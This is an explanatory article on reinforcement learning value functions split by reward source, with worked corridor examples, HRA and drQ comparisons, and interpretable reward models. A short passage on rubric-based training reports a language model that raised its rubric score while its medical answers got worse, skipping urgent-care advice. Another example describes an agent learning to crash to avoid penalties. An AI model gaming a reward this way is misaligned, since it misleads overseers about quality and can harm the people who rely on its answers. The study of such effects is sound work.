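# Value functions split by reward source: what they record about why a state is worth reaching

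## How a learned value loses the reason for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect reward. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that the designer has attached to certain events. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Rewards often come late. For example, a robot that picks up a key may receive no reward until it has used the key to open a door and found what lies behind it. Agents therefore learn a value for each state, an estimate of the reward still to come if they follow their policy from there.

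The estimated value of a state is usually a single number. This is enough for choosing between states, but it doesn't distinguish a state worth 12 because of food from one worth 12 because of gold. Researchers have built agents that store more, and the simplest of these designs keeps a separate value for each source of reward. To judge what the richer designs recover, we need to know what information the single number loses and at which step of learning.

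### Values, critics and actors

For a given policy, the value of a state s is

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less, and E stands for the average over whatever is random in the environment and in the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum with one change: the agent first takes action a, and follows its policy only from then on. Reward is what one step pays, while value forecasts what all the coming steps will pay. A recent textbook, Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing the two at the head of a list of practical pitfalls.

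An agent's critic estimates values, and its actor chooses actions. Some agents have no separate actor and take the action with the highest Q-value. In others, the critic trains the actor, which becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic predicted. Either way, the agent needs only one number per option to rank its options, which is a good part of why agents still use a single number.

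### A corridor with two rewards

In a simple example, an agent moves through a corridor of five states. It starts at S, picks up a key at K, opens a locked door at D, and goes on to F and then G. Its policy is always to move forward. Entering F gives a reward of 4 from the source "food". Entering G gives a reward of 10 from the source "gold" and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). No other step gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

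The true values follow by working backwards:

- V(F) = 10, because the next step pays the gold and nothing comes after it.
- V(D) = 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.
- V(K) = 0 + 0.9 × 13 = 11.7.
- V(S) = 0 + 0.9 × 11.7 = 10.53.

D has the highest value, even though the only event there is a door opening. F has a lower value than D because an agent at F has already received its food, and value counts only future reward.

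### How reward moves back through the states

An agent that does not know the corridor in advance has to learn these numbers from experience. It could wait until the episode is over, add up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and move the stored values towards those totals. Methods of this kind go by the name Monte Carlo. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After each step from a state s to a next state s′ with reward r, it makes the update

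V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α, the learning rate, sets how far the stored value moves. The bracket holds the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. In their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton and Barto call this bootstrapping, because the update rests partly on an estimate that the agent already has. The value of the final state stays at zero.

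Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used an early form of temporal-difference learning, adjusting its evaluation of one position by comparing it with the evaluation of the next. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) supplied the first formal results and explained the method with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, a temporal-difference learner raises its estimate for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. The update uses Tuesday's figure of 75 per cent but not the clouds or pressure readings behind it.

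The same thing happens in the corridor. All values start at zero and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces V(s) with r + γV(s′). The agent updates each state's value as it leaves that state.

| After episode | V(S) | V(K) | V(D) | V(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 11.7 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 10.53 | 11.7 | 13 | 10 |

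In the first episode, only the values of D and F change, each by the reward on the step after it. S and K stay at zero because the states after them still have a value of zero. In the second episode, K rises to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 because D is now 4, and then D rises to 13 because F is now 10. The effect of each reward moves back one state per episode, so the food reward reaches S in the third episode and the gold reward in the fourth, when V(S) rises from 3.24 to its correct value.

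The update that makes K correct computes 0 + 0.9 × 13, and the 13 is the only information it uses from D. That 13 was originally 4 plus 9, but the total doesn't show this. The value stored at K therefore contains no information about food, gold or the way through the door.

A learner can lose the reason for a value even without bootstrapping. A Monte Carlo learner with the same learning rate would get all four values right after one episode, using the full list of rewards, but it would then store only the totals. The loss comes from adding rewards, which happens at two points. The reward function usually adds its terms into one reward before the critic receives them, and the update then adds the present reward to all the later ones. A designer can postpone the first addition. *VaDar* (2026) isolates that choice by comparing two agents with the same learning algorithm, network sizes and per-step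 signals for task and safety. The baseline adds the two signals into one reward before the update, and the *VaDar* agent combines them only afterwards.

### What acting on a bare number looks like

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this kind of storage caching. The agent stores a single number for the long-run value of a situation or action, with no link to the outcomes that the number sums up. They contrast caching with tree search, in which the agent remembers what leads to what and works out the value when it needs it.

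The evidence comes from rats that learned to press a lever and then enter a food magazine for a pellet. After training, the experimenters made the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and watched whether the rats still pressed. They gave no pellets during the test, so the rats could learn nothing new from it. Moderately trained rats pressed less, but rats trained for a long time on one lever and one food kept pressing, as one would expect if they acted on a cached value that still included a pellet they no longer wanted. Similarly, if the designer removed the gold from the corridor agent's task, K would keep its value of 11.7 until new episodes corrected it.

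The rat experiments illustrate the point but don't prove it, because rats with long training on two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to the spoiling. Daw and colleagues explain this by supposing that the brain runs both systems and relies on whichever is more certain. They aimed to match the pattern of the results, not the exact figures. Tree search would keep the reasons, since it stores the path from key to door to gold. Cached values are attractive because tree search takes time and memory, and its errors build up as the search goes deeper.

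### Three questions that one number leaves open

A fuller record at K could answer any of three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

You can't tell from a state's value which source the reward comes from. Suppose that entering F gives a food reward of 13 and entering G gives no reward. V(D) is still 13, V(K) is still 11.7 and V(S) is still 10.53, but all of that value now comes from food.

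A record of the reward's source would not include where the reward arrives. Suppose that gold is the only source. A corridor with 13 in gold at F and another with about 14.44 in gold at G both give D, K and S the same values as before, and the record would contain "gold" in both cases.

A value computed for the agent's actual policy doesn't show whether the agent needs a state to get the reward. Suppose that the door is unlocked, and that beside K there is a second room, also one step from S and one step from D. If the agent still happens to walk through K, its values stay the same, as do the sources and places of its rewards, even though it could now skip the key and lose nothing. Whether K is necessary depends on what would happen if the agent didn't go through it, which these values don't cover because the agent's policy goes through K.

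The literature on explaining agents mostly covers source and place, but separately. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes two complementary ways to break up a Q-value, by reward component and by time. (In the corridor, time and place are equivalent because each step has its own location.) Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two choices have Q-values of 3.26 and 3.52. These values are close, even though one path leads to a single late reward and the other to several small early ones. The Q-value is the sum of the expected rewards at each step, but nobody can recover those rewards from the sum. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable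 Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make the same point, that a value doesn't show when and where the agent expects its rewards.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove this problem with a small example. Their agent chooses between two first moves, and after either one the best second move gives a reward of 2. The starting state therefore has a value of 2 whichever route the agent takes, and no method that uses only that value can identify the route. The proof relies on a tie between equally good policies. Even without a tie, running the agent in a simulator may not reveal what it learned to expect, because a simulation shows what the agent will actually meet. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated how often it would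 go bust. They therefore collect the expected future states during training, alongside the values.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only 31 works that explain an agent's action by its expected outcomes, fewer than for any other way of explaining an action. Sixteen used predicted future states and ten used predicted rewards.

### What a trained critic still contains

A critic can still hold some trace of the reasons behind its values. A single output is only a number, but comparing a neural network's outputs across many states can reveal a good deal. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined an ordinary single-output critic from an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In Crafter the agent can mine a diamond only if it carries an iron pickaxe. They took recorded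 states and added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe, changing nothing else. In 95.61 per cent of cases the critic gave its highest value to the version with both. In the matching test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67 per cent. The critic's estimate therefore depended on whether the agent was equipped to collect a diamond, beyond any simple association between diamonds and reward.

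Comparing four edited states yielded information about means and ends from a critic that nobody had designed to supply it, but the researchers had to know the mining rule beforehand to choose the edits. The comparison shows what the value depends on, but researchers still have to infer which reward explains the rise in value. That is fairly easy in a game with published rules and harder elsewhere.

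### Designs that store more

For any design that stores more than one number, then, the question is how much of the reason for reaching a state it preserves, and whether it can tell a means, such as the key, from an end, such as the gold. The main candidates are these:

- A critic with one value per reward source keeps food and gold apart all the way back to S, an approach that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) used to show people why an agent acts as it does and that Xiaomi's driving system *DriveZero* (2026) uses in training.
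- Other agents make a single cut, holding the value of an exploration bonus apart from that of the task, or the value of costs apart from that of rewards.
- A return distribution, which is easy to mistake for a split by source, stores the probabilities of different total rewards instead of their average alone.
- General value functions predict the sum of any signal the designer picks, under any policy and stopping rule, and the Horde architecture learns many of them side by side.
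- A goal-conditioned value function takes the goal as a second input, so that one network can give K one value for reaching F and another for reaching G.
- Successor features are expected discounted sums of the features of future states, and they yield a value once someone multiplies them by a set of reward weights.

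## Reward sources and the ways to split a reward

Before a critic can keep food apart from gold, somebody has to divide the reward into food and gold. The usual way is to write the reward as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₙRₙ(s, a)

R is the reward for taking action a in state s. Each named term Rᵢ is a reward source, and the weight wᵢ is a fixed number that sets how much the source counts. In the corridor, the sources are food and gold, and both weights are 1.

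Designers often write a reward as a sum of terms for reasons unrelated to critics. In Lunar Lander, a standard test task, an agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad with as little fuel as possible. The reward has separate terms for landing, crashing and firing the engines, and others for things like angle and speed that guide the craft down. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the critic for tasks of this kind. They only had to expose terms already in the code, and the total reward stayed the same.

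As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, each term in the weighted sum can be a non-linear function of the state. A fuel penalty could rise with the square of the thrust, and a landing bonus could require both legs to touch the ground at once. Only the combination has to be linear. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the weighted component values add up to the true value, as long as they are all evaluated under the policy that the agent follows. Because the weights stay outside the component values, a designer can change a weight and re-evaluate the same policy without changing what each component critic has to predict.

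### Many splits of the same total

A total doesn't determine its parts. Here are three ways to divide the 10 for entering G between two sources:

| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Source B | 0 | 5 | −2 |

The agent's total reward and best policy are the same in all three cases, but the records differ. Under the third split, the critic at D would show 10.8 from the gold's source A and −1.8 from source B. A reader would reasonably take B for a penalty, although nothing in the corridor penalizes the agent. A designer can make infinitely many such splits by adding any function of the state to one term and subtracting it from another.

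*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) gives two valid but useless ways to split a reward. One divides the reward into equal shares, and the other assigns all of it to one source and none to the others. Neither provides any information beyond the unsplit reward.

Other splits are useful, though not as explanations. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, split rewards to make learning easier. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, rewards run from 10 for a small pellet to 5,000 for a moving banana, a range that conventional algorithms handle badly. One of their schemes sorts rewards by size. For rewards between 0 and 100, it has one source for rewards up to 1, another for those above 1 and up to 10, and a third for anything larger. They also describe a split into positive and negative rewards, and one in which every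 source is a copy of the whole reward, with weights that add up to 1. Sorting the corridor's rewards by size or by sign would put the 4 for food and the 10 for gold in the same source. Both splits are correct, but neither would show whether K is worth reaching for food or for gold.

A label therefore means only what the designer put into the term. *TalkToAgent* uses a language model to read the reward function's code and return a version with separate components, each with a short name. This seems a sensible way to recover what a programmer meant, at least where the code has one line per objective. But the language model works from the code and a brief description of the system, not from anything the agent has done. If it swapped two of the names, the components would still add up to the same reward, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

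### Rewards that do not add

Sometimes a designer doesn't want plenty of gold to make up for a lack of food, and so combines the two by a minimum or a product. Component values then no longer determine the value of the whole. To see why, compare the usual corridor with one where entering F gives 4 in food and 9 in gold, and entering G gives nothing. In both corridors, D has a component value of 4 for food and 9 for gold. Its overall value depends on how the two rewards combine at each step:

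| Combination at each step | V(D), food at F and gold at G | V(D), both at F |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 13 | 13 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 36 |

In the usual corridor, food and gold never arrive on the same step, so the minimum and the product of the two rewards are always zero. Another corridor can have the same separate values, 4 and 9, but a value of 4 for the minimum instead of 0, so no formula can compute that value from the pair alone. It can still be bounded. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best achievable value for the minimum of several rewards is at most the smallest of the best values for the separate rewards, and that the best value for their maximum is at least the largest. Exact results exist under narrower assumptions, such as tasks that all end in the same states.

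An agent can still learn an ordinary value for the minimum, since the minimum is one number per step like any other reward. A designer could even enter it as a single source, losing only the breakdown into food and gold.

Applying the minimum to the totals for the whole episode causes a further problem. An agent that reaches F with food gains by going on to the gold, but one that somehow reached F without food gains nothing, because its smaller total stays at zero. Both agents are in the same state, so a value for F alone can't be right for both. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) attributes this problem to the Bellman equation, which links a state's value to the next state's and assumes that rewards add up over time. One remedy is to include the rewards collected so far in the state. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement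 Learning* (2024) develops a separate value-based method for the minimum. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies methods that adjust the policy directly, where the non-linear combination biases the estimates.

Designers still have good reasons to give up the sum, as recent work on language models shows. In rubric-based training, a language model judges an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how this affected Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria left out of training. Meeting easy criteria could make up for omitting a decision such as whether the patient needed emergency care. In reply to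 "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The proposed remedy groups the criteria and multiplies the yes-or-no verdicts within each group, so one miss loses the credit for the whole group. A specific failure, such as delaying urgent care, also voids a group's credit. With both changes, the score on the physicians' criteria reached 36.8 and the rubric score 35.0. The physicians' score is still well below the untrained model's, so compensation was probably not the only problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a blunter rule, which keeps the weighted sum but sets it to zero if the answer fails an essential criterion.

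Multiplying criterion scores makes it harder to tell which criterion produced the reward. If a group's reward is 1 only when two criteria both hold, failing either one loses the whole reward, so each seems to deserve all the credit. The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* still adds the group rewards together, with two to five groups per question, so a critic could keep a separate value for each group but not for each criterion inside it.

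### Splits learned from the total

If nobody has written the reward as a sum, an algorithm can look for a split, but it needs some way to choose among infinitely many. Grimm and Singh set two requirements. The agent should be able to obtain each source without obtaining the others, and no source should be trivial, meaning zero everywhere. Write Uᵢ(s | πⱼ) for the value counted from source i when the agent starts in s and follows πⱼ, the best policy for source j. In their simplest form, the criteria are

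J_nontrivial = E[ Σᵢ Uᵢ(s | πᵢ) ]

J_independent = E[ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Uᵢ(s | πⱼ) ]

where E averages over starting states. The first sum measures how much the agent collects of each source while pursuing it, and the second how much it collects of each source while pursuing a different one. The algorithm looks for the split with the largest J_nontrivial − J_independent.

Suppose the agent is at a fork. Stepping left gives a reward of 4 from food, stepping right gives a reward of 10 from gold, and either step ends the episode.

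| Split | J_nontrivial | J_independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and gold | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Two equal halves | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Everything and nothing | 10 | 4 or 10 | 6 or 0 |

The split into food and gold clearly scores best. The last row depends on which way the agent goes when its source gives no reward anywhere. But the criteria can separate sources only where the agent can choose between them. In the corridor, if the agent can only move forward, it collects the same rewards whichever source it is pursuing, so every split into two sources scores 13 − 13 = 0 from D, including the one into food and gold.

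In the actual algorithm, a neural network gives each source a positive share of the reward in each state, and the shares add up to one. A reward of 10 therefore can't be split into 12 and −2. Other networks learn the best policy for each source. Comparing the policies takes several runs from the same state, so the method works only where the experimenter can reset the environment to a chosen state.

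Grimm and Singh first tried the method on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. With four sources, it assigned each corner its own source, and with two, it divided the grid into halves. Some runs failed, including one that put all four corners into a single source. The failed runs scored lower on the combined criterion, so the researchers could train several splits and keep the best. They then split the rewards of the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest into as many as eight sources. The algorithm assigned nearly every reward entirely to one source. On a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means no sharing, the averages ranged from 0.940 to 0.995.

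The Atari sources mostly corresponded to regions of the screen. This follows from the criteria, since an agent can most easily pursue one reward without the others when the rewards are in different places. But a record of such sources shows more about where the reward arrives than about what it is for.

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to split a reward without resets. Its network has two or three channels, each of which predicts a return distribution (the probabilities of different total rewards) for its own unnamed part of the reward. The network combines these into one distribution for the full reward, and training compares only this combined distribution with the rewards received. To avoid the useless splits, an extra term in the training objective favours channels that predict the highest returns for different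 actions. On six Atari games, the agents learned better than Rainbow, a strong agent with a single distribution.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and scores by shooting sharks and rescuing divers. Lin and colleagues found that one of their two channels supplied most of the reward when the submarine surfaced with divers and refilled its oxygen, and the other did when it shot sharks. When each channel controlled the submarine alone, the surface channel kept it near the top, while the shark channel made it attack and soon run out of oxygen. The two tests agree, but the surface channel doesn't match a single reward source. It mixes rescuing divers, which scores points, with refilling oxygen, which the submarine needs to survive and keep scoring. A split learned from the total reward can therefore combine a source of reward with something that only helps the agent earn it.

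*LOD* (2025) starts from richer data, the separate rewards of several agents over time. It applies factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many series by a few shared ones, and then splits the critic to match the resulting factors, which are still unnamed.

### What a learned source means to a reader

A person or a language model names the learned sources afterwards, and a name can be wrong. Most recent work on this problem concerns reward models, networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then supply the reward for training a language model. The last layer of such a network is usually linear, so if researchers can rewrite its input as a sum of features, they can also write the reward as a sum of terms. *IR³* (2026) uses this to produce a scorecard for each reward. A different set of features with the same sum would give a different scorecard for the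 same reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) narrows the choice by allowing no negative factors or weights and by pushing most factors towards zero.

A split reward model can predict preferences well, but that is weak evidence that its parts stand for anything a person would recognise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, split a reward model into heads along the main directions in which preferred answers differed from rejected ones. One head did best on both user-friendliness and humour, and another on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. When the researchers fitted the weights of 100 heads to a few examples of each preference, accuracy on one test reached 0.900, compared with 0.714 for a single trained head. But 100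 random heads fitted the same way reached 0.848. The researchers say they did not examine each head by hand.

Language models can now propose names for many features at once. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o read the texts that activated each feature and described one feature as structured, analytical content and another as ethical considerations. Such descriptions can be imprecise. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) links one feature to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", but the feature also responds to common function words, and the paper calls this reading only suggestive.

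*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that learned features can mean something, because it tests the descriptions given to them. Movva and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the two answers in a pair, had a language model describe each one, and discarded any description that did not help a second model predict where the feature was active. The features achieved 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. In one dataset, annotators wrote down why they preferred an answer, and 60.4 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, against 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive ones. Movva and colleagues caution that a short description rarely covers everything a feature responds to, and that a feature may correlate with people's choices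 without causing them.

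## Critics with one value per reward source

Once the reward has named sources, a critic can learn a value for each source instead of one value for the total. The component value of a state s for source i is

Vᵢ(s) = E[ rᵢ,₁ + γrᵢ,₂ + γ²rᵢ,₃ + … ]

where rᵢ,₁ is the part of the next step's reward that comes from source i, rᵢ,₂ is the same part one step later, and so on. This is the ordinary definition of value, except that it ignores the other sources. In practice the critic is usually one neural network with several heads. A head is an output that shares the network's earlier layers with the other outputs.

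### Why the components add up

For a fixed policy, and with every weight equal to 1, the proof takes three lines:

V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ ]

V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Σᵢ rᵢ,ₜ ]

V(s) = Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rᵢ,ₜ ] = Σᵢ Vᵢ(s)

The first line is the definition of value. The second replaces each reward with the sum of its parts, one from each source, and the third moves that sum outside the average. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the same result for action values with any fixed weights.

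In the corridor, the component values are:

| State | Food | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| K | 3.6 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| S | 3.24 | 7.29 | 10.53 |

An agent can learn this table with a separate temporal-difference update for each source. The update at K multiplies D's two values, 4 and 9, by 0.9 to get 3.6 and 8.1. Bootstrapping still discards the path, but the values for food and gold stay separate all the way back to S. In the earlier variant where all the reward is food, K would have the components 11.7 and 0, so its stored values differ between the two corridors.

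The proof also shows why all the components have to be values of the policy that the agent follows. E averages over that policy's choices, so the third line holds only if every source's average is for the same policy. Much of the difference between the published methods is in how they treat this condition.

### Which action comes next

The corridor agent can only move forward, so its policy is never in doubt. An agent that is still learning which action to take has a harder problem. With a learning rate of 1, it updates the action value for source i by

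Qᵢ(s, a) ← rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

and it has to assume some next action a′.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values and picks the action with the highest sum. If the subagents learn by Sarsa, which updates Q-values using the action the agent actually takes next, the whole agent reaches a globally optimal policy. The agent behaves worse overall if they learn by Q-learning, which updates each subagent's Q-values using the next action that subagent rates highest, because the arbitrator may choose a different action.

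Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) designed Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) to make learning faster, as described in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. HRA uses Q-learning in each head, although they state that the summed values generally don't lead to the best policy.

Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) changes HRA's update slightly. It finds the action with the highest summed value in the next state and uses that action to update every head. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues adapted it from an earlier algorithm for teams of agents in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), because they wanted component values that could explain an agent's decisions.

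| Method | Next action a′ in the update for source i | Policy that the learned values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The action with the highest Qᵢ(s′, a′) | A different one for each source, the best for that source alone |
| Q-decomposition with Sarsa | The action the agent takes next | The agent's policy during learning, including its exploration |
| drQ | The action with the highest Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) | The best policy for the total reward |

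### A treasure, a gold bar and an agent that waits

A small example shows how much the choice matters. An agent stands just below a treasure and has three actions. "Up" takes the treasure, which gives a reward of 15 and ends the episode. "Wait" leaves the agent where it is. "Away" is the first of three steps towards a gold bar. The third step collects the bar, which gives a reward of 10 and also ends the episode. The agent can turn back on the way. The discount factor is 0.9.

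| Action | HRA: treasure + gold | HRA total | drQ: treasure + gold | drQ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 15 + 0 | 15 | 15 + 0 | 15 |
| Wait | 13.5 + 7.29 | 20.79 | 13.5 + 0 | 13.5 |
| Away | 12.15 + 8.1 | 20.25 | 12.15 + 0 | 12.15 |

In HRA, the treasure head gives waiting a value of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, since the agent could still go up on the next step. The gold head gives it 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, since the agent could still set off for the gold. Each value is correct for an agent pursuing only that reward. HRA adds them to get 20.79, but no agent can collect both rewards because either one ends the episode. The HRA agent therefore prefers waiting to going up, faces the same choice on the next step, and waits forever, so its policy has a true value of zero.

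With drQ, both heads estimate the return from waiting and then going up. The gold component is therefore zero, waiting is worth 13.5, and the agent takes the treasure.

Sarsa also avoids the mistake, but its values include the agent's exploration. Suppose that, while learning, the agent goes up nine times in ten and otherwise waits. The value W of waiting then satisfies W = 0.9 × (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × W), which gives about 13.35 instead of 13.5. That is right for the exploring agent but slightly low for the agent people will use later, which doesn't explore. Juozapaitis and colleagues object to Sarsa for this reason. They argue that reducing exploration during training wouldn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

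Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when the agent stores drQ's components in a table, each component Qᵢ(s, a) converges with probability one to its value under the optimal policy. The usual conditions for Q-learning apply: the agent must update every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number.

The total is the easy part. If we add up drQ's updates over all the sources, we get

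Σᵢ rᵢ + γ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′) = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

which is ordinary Q-learning, so the standard proofs apply. The components are harder because early in training the best action for the sum keeps changing, and the standard argument, which needs each update to bring the estimates closer to a fixed answer, fails. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that it does apply after a finite number of updates.

Ties complicate reading the components as reasons. If going left gives 10 in food and going right gives 10 in gold, both policies are optimal, with a total of 10. The food and gold components are (10, 0) for going left and (0, 10) for going right, so they depend on how the agent breaks the tie.

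### The same mistake in Cliffworld

The example simplifies what Juozapaitis and colleagues saw in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. They trained neural-network versions of all three methods. Because the grid was small, they could compute the true component values of each learned policy and compare them with the network's estimates.

The drQ and Sarsa agents learned the optimal policy, and their components had almost no error by the end. The HRA agent failed, and its components stayed far from the true values. In the cell directly below the larger treasure, it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ran out. Its gold head gave extra value to each of the three actions that didn't end the episode, because the agent could still have fetched gold afterwards. Anyone reading those values would think the agent was staying partly for the gold, but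 it was never going to collect any.

HRA also failed in Lunar Lander, where the agent learned to crash. The heads for fuel, speed and stability each estimated value as if the agent would follow a policy that served only that term, and crashing early meant fewer penalties. The drQ and Sarsa agents learned to land.

### What HRA gains by breaking the condition

Despite these failures, HRA's update is attractive because each head has a much simpler function to learn. The best route through a field of fruit depends on where all the fruit is, but the best route to one particular fruit depends only on the positions of the agent and that fruit.

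van Seijen and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in any episode. Each fruit gave a reward of 1, and HRA had ten heads, one per location. It clearly outperformed DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, even though both used the same network. Restricting each head's input to the agent's position and its own fruit improved HRA further, but the same restriction made DQN worse.

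The best HRA agent in this test didn't use the separate maximum. Its heads estimated the value of moving at random, so they all described the same policy and their values added up correctly to the value of a random walk. But the agent then took the action with the highest total, so its components estimated the rewards from a random walk rather than from the agent's own behavior.

In the larger test, Ms. Pac-Man, HRA had a head for each pellet, fruit and ghost. The heads used nearly 1,800 small value functions, each estimating how readily a random walk would reach one location on one of the game's four maps. To get an object's value, HRA multiplied the estimate for its location by the object's reward.

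| Player | Score, fixed start | Score, random starts |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |

Receiving the positions of the objects instead of raw pixels doesn't explain HRA's result, because A3C, another standard agent, got similar input and scored only 2,423 and 589. But HRA had other help, including two extra heads for exploration and a good deal of built-in knowledge about how the game works. One version reached the maximum score of 999,990 by recording the moves that had completed each level and repeating them. This worked because the game plays out the same way every time, so the score is little evidence that splitting values helps.

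These impressive scores are evidence that the agent plays well, but they don't show that its value functions record why a state is worth reaching. A pellet's value in this system depends on how easily a random walk would reach it, whether or not Ms. Pac-Man is about to eat it. When few pellets remained, the ghost penalties outweighed everything else and the agent had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore rescaled the combined values of the scoring heads to lie between 0 and 1, so the totals no longer represented points.

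### States that trap the agent

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues worked out when an agent with one value function per reward source gets stuck in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They call each learner an advisor and distinguish three ways for it to estimate future reward, based on what it assumes the agent will do next. Egocentric planning, used by HRA, assumes the agent will take the action that is best for that advisor. Agnostic planning assumes random actions, and empathic planning, used by drQ, assumes the action with the highest total value across advisors.

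Egocentric planning overestimates because it adds up each advisor's maximum instead of taking the maximum of the sum:

Σⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a)

The two sides are equal if one action is best for every advisor; otherwise the left side is larger. Laroche and colleagues define an attractor as a state where this excess is so large that staying put would score higher than any action that leaves that state.

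We can see this at the earlier fork, where taking either the 4 in food on the left or the 10 in gold on the right ends the episode. If the agent can also wait, egocentric planning scores waiting at 0.9 × (4 + 10) = 12.6, so the agent never moves. It would take the gold only if the discount factor were below 10/14, or about 0.71.

An attractor can occur even without rewards that end the episode. In another example from the same paper, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, and a step towards any one fruit is a step away from the other two. Pushing against the wall scores 3γ², and moving towards a fruit scores γ + 2γ³. With a discount factor of 0.9, the scores are 2.43 and about 2.36, and pushing against the wall scores higher for any discount factor between 0.5 and 1. Adding randomness to the agent's choices wouldn't help, because the scores aren't tied.

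Laroche and colleagues prove that a low discount factor prevents attractors in deterministic tasks where the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. With four possible actions, the guarantee holds for discount factors up to 1/3. However, a low discount factor can also distort the critic's record of why a state is worth reaching. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.4, the gold's contribution at S would fall from 7.29 to 0.64, the same as the food's. The critic would then record gold and food as equal reasons for being at S, although the gold is worth two and a half times as much.

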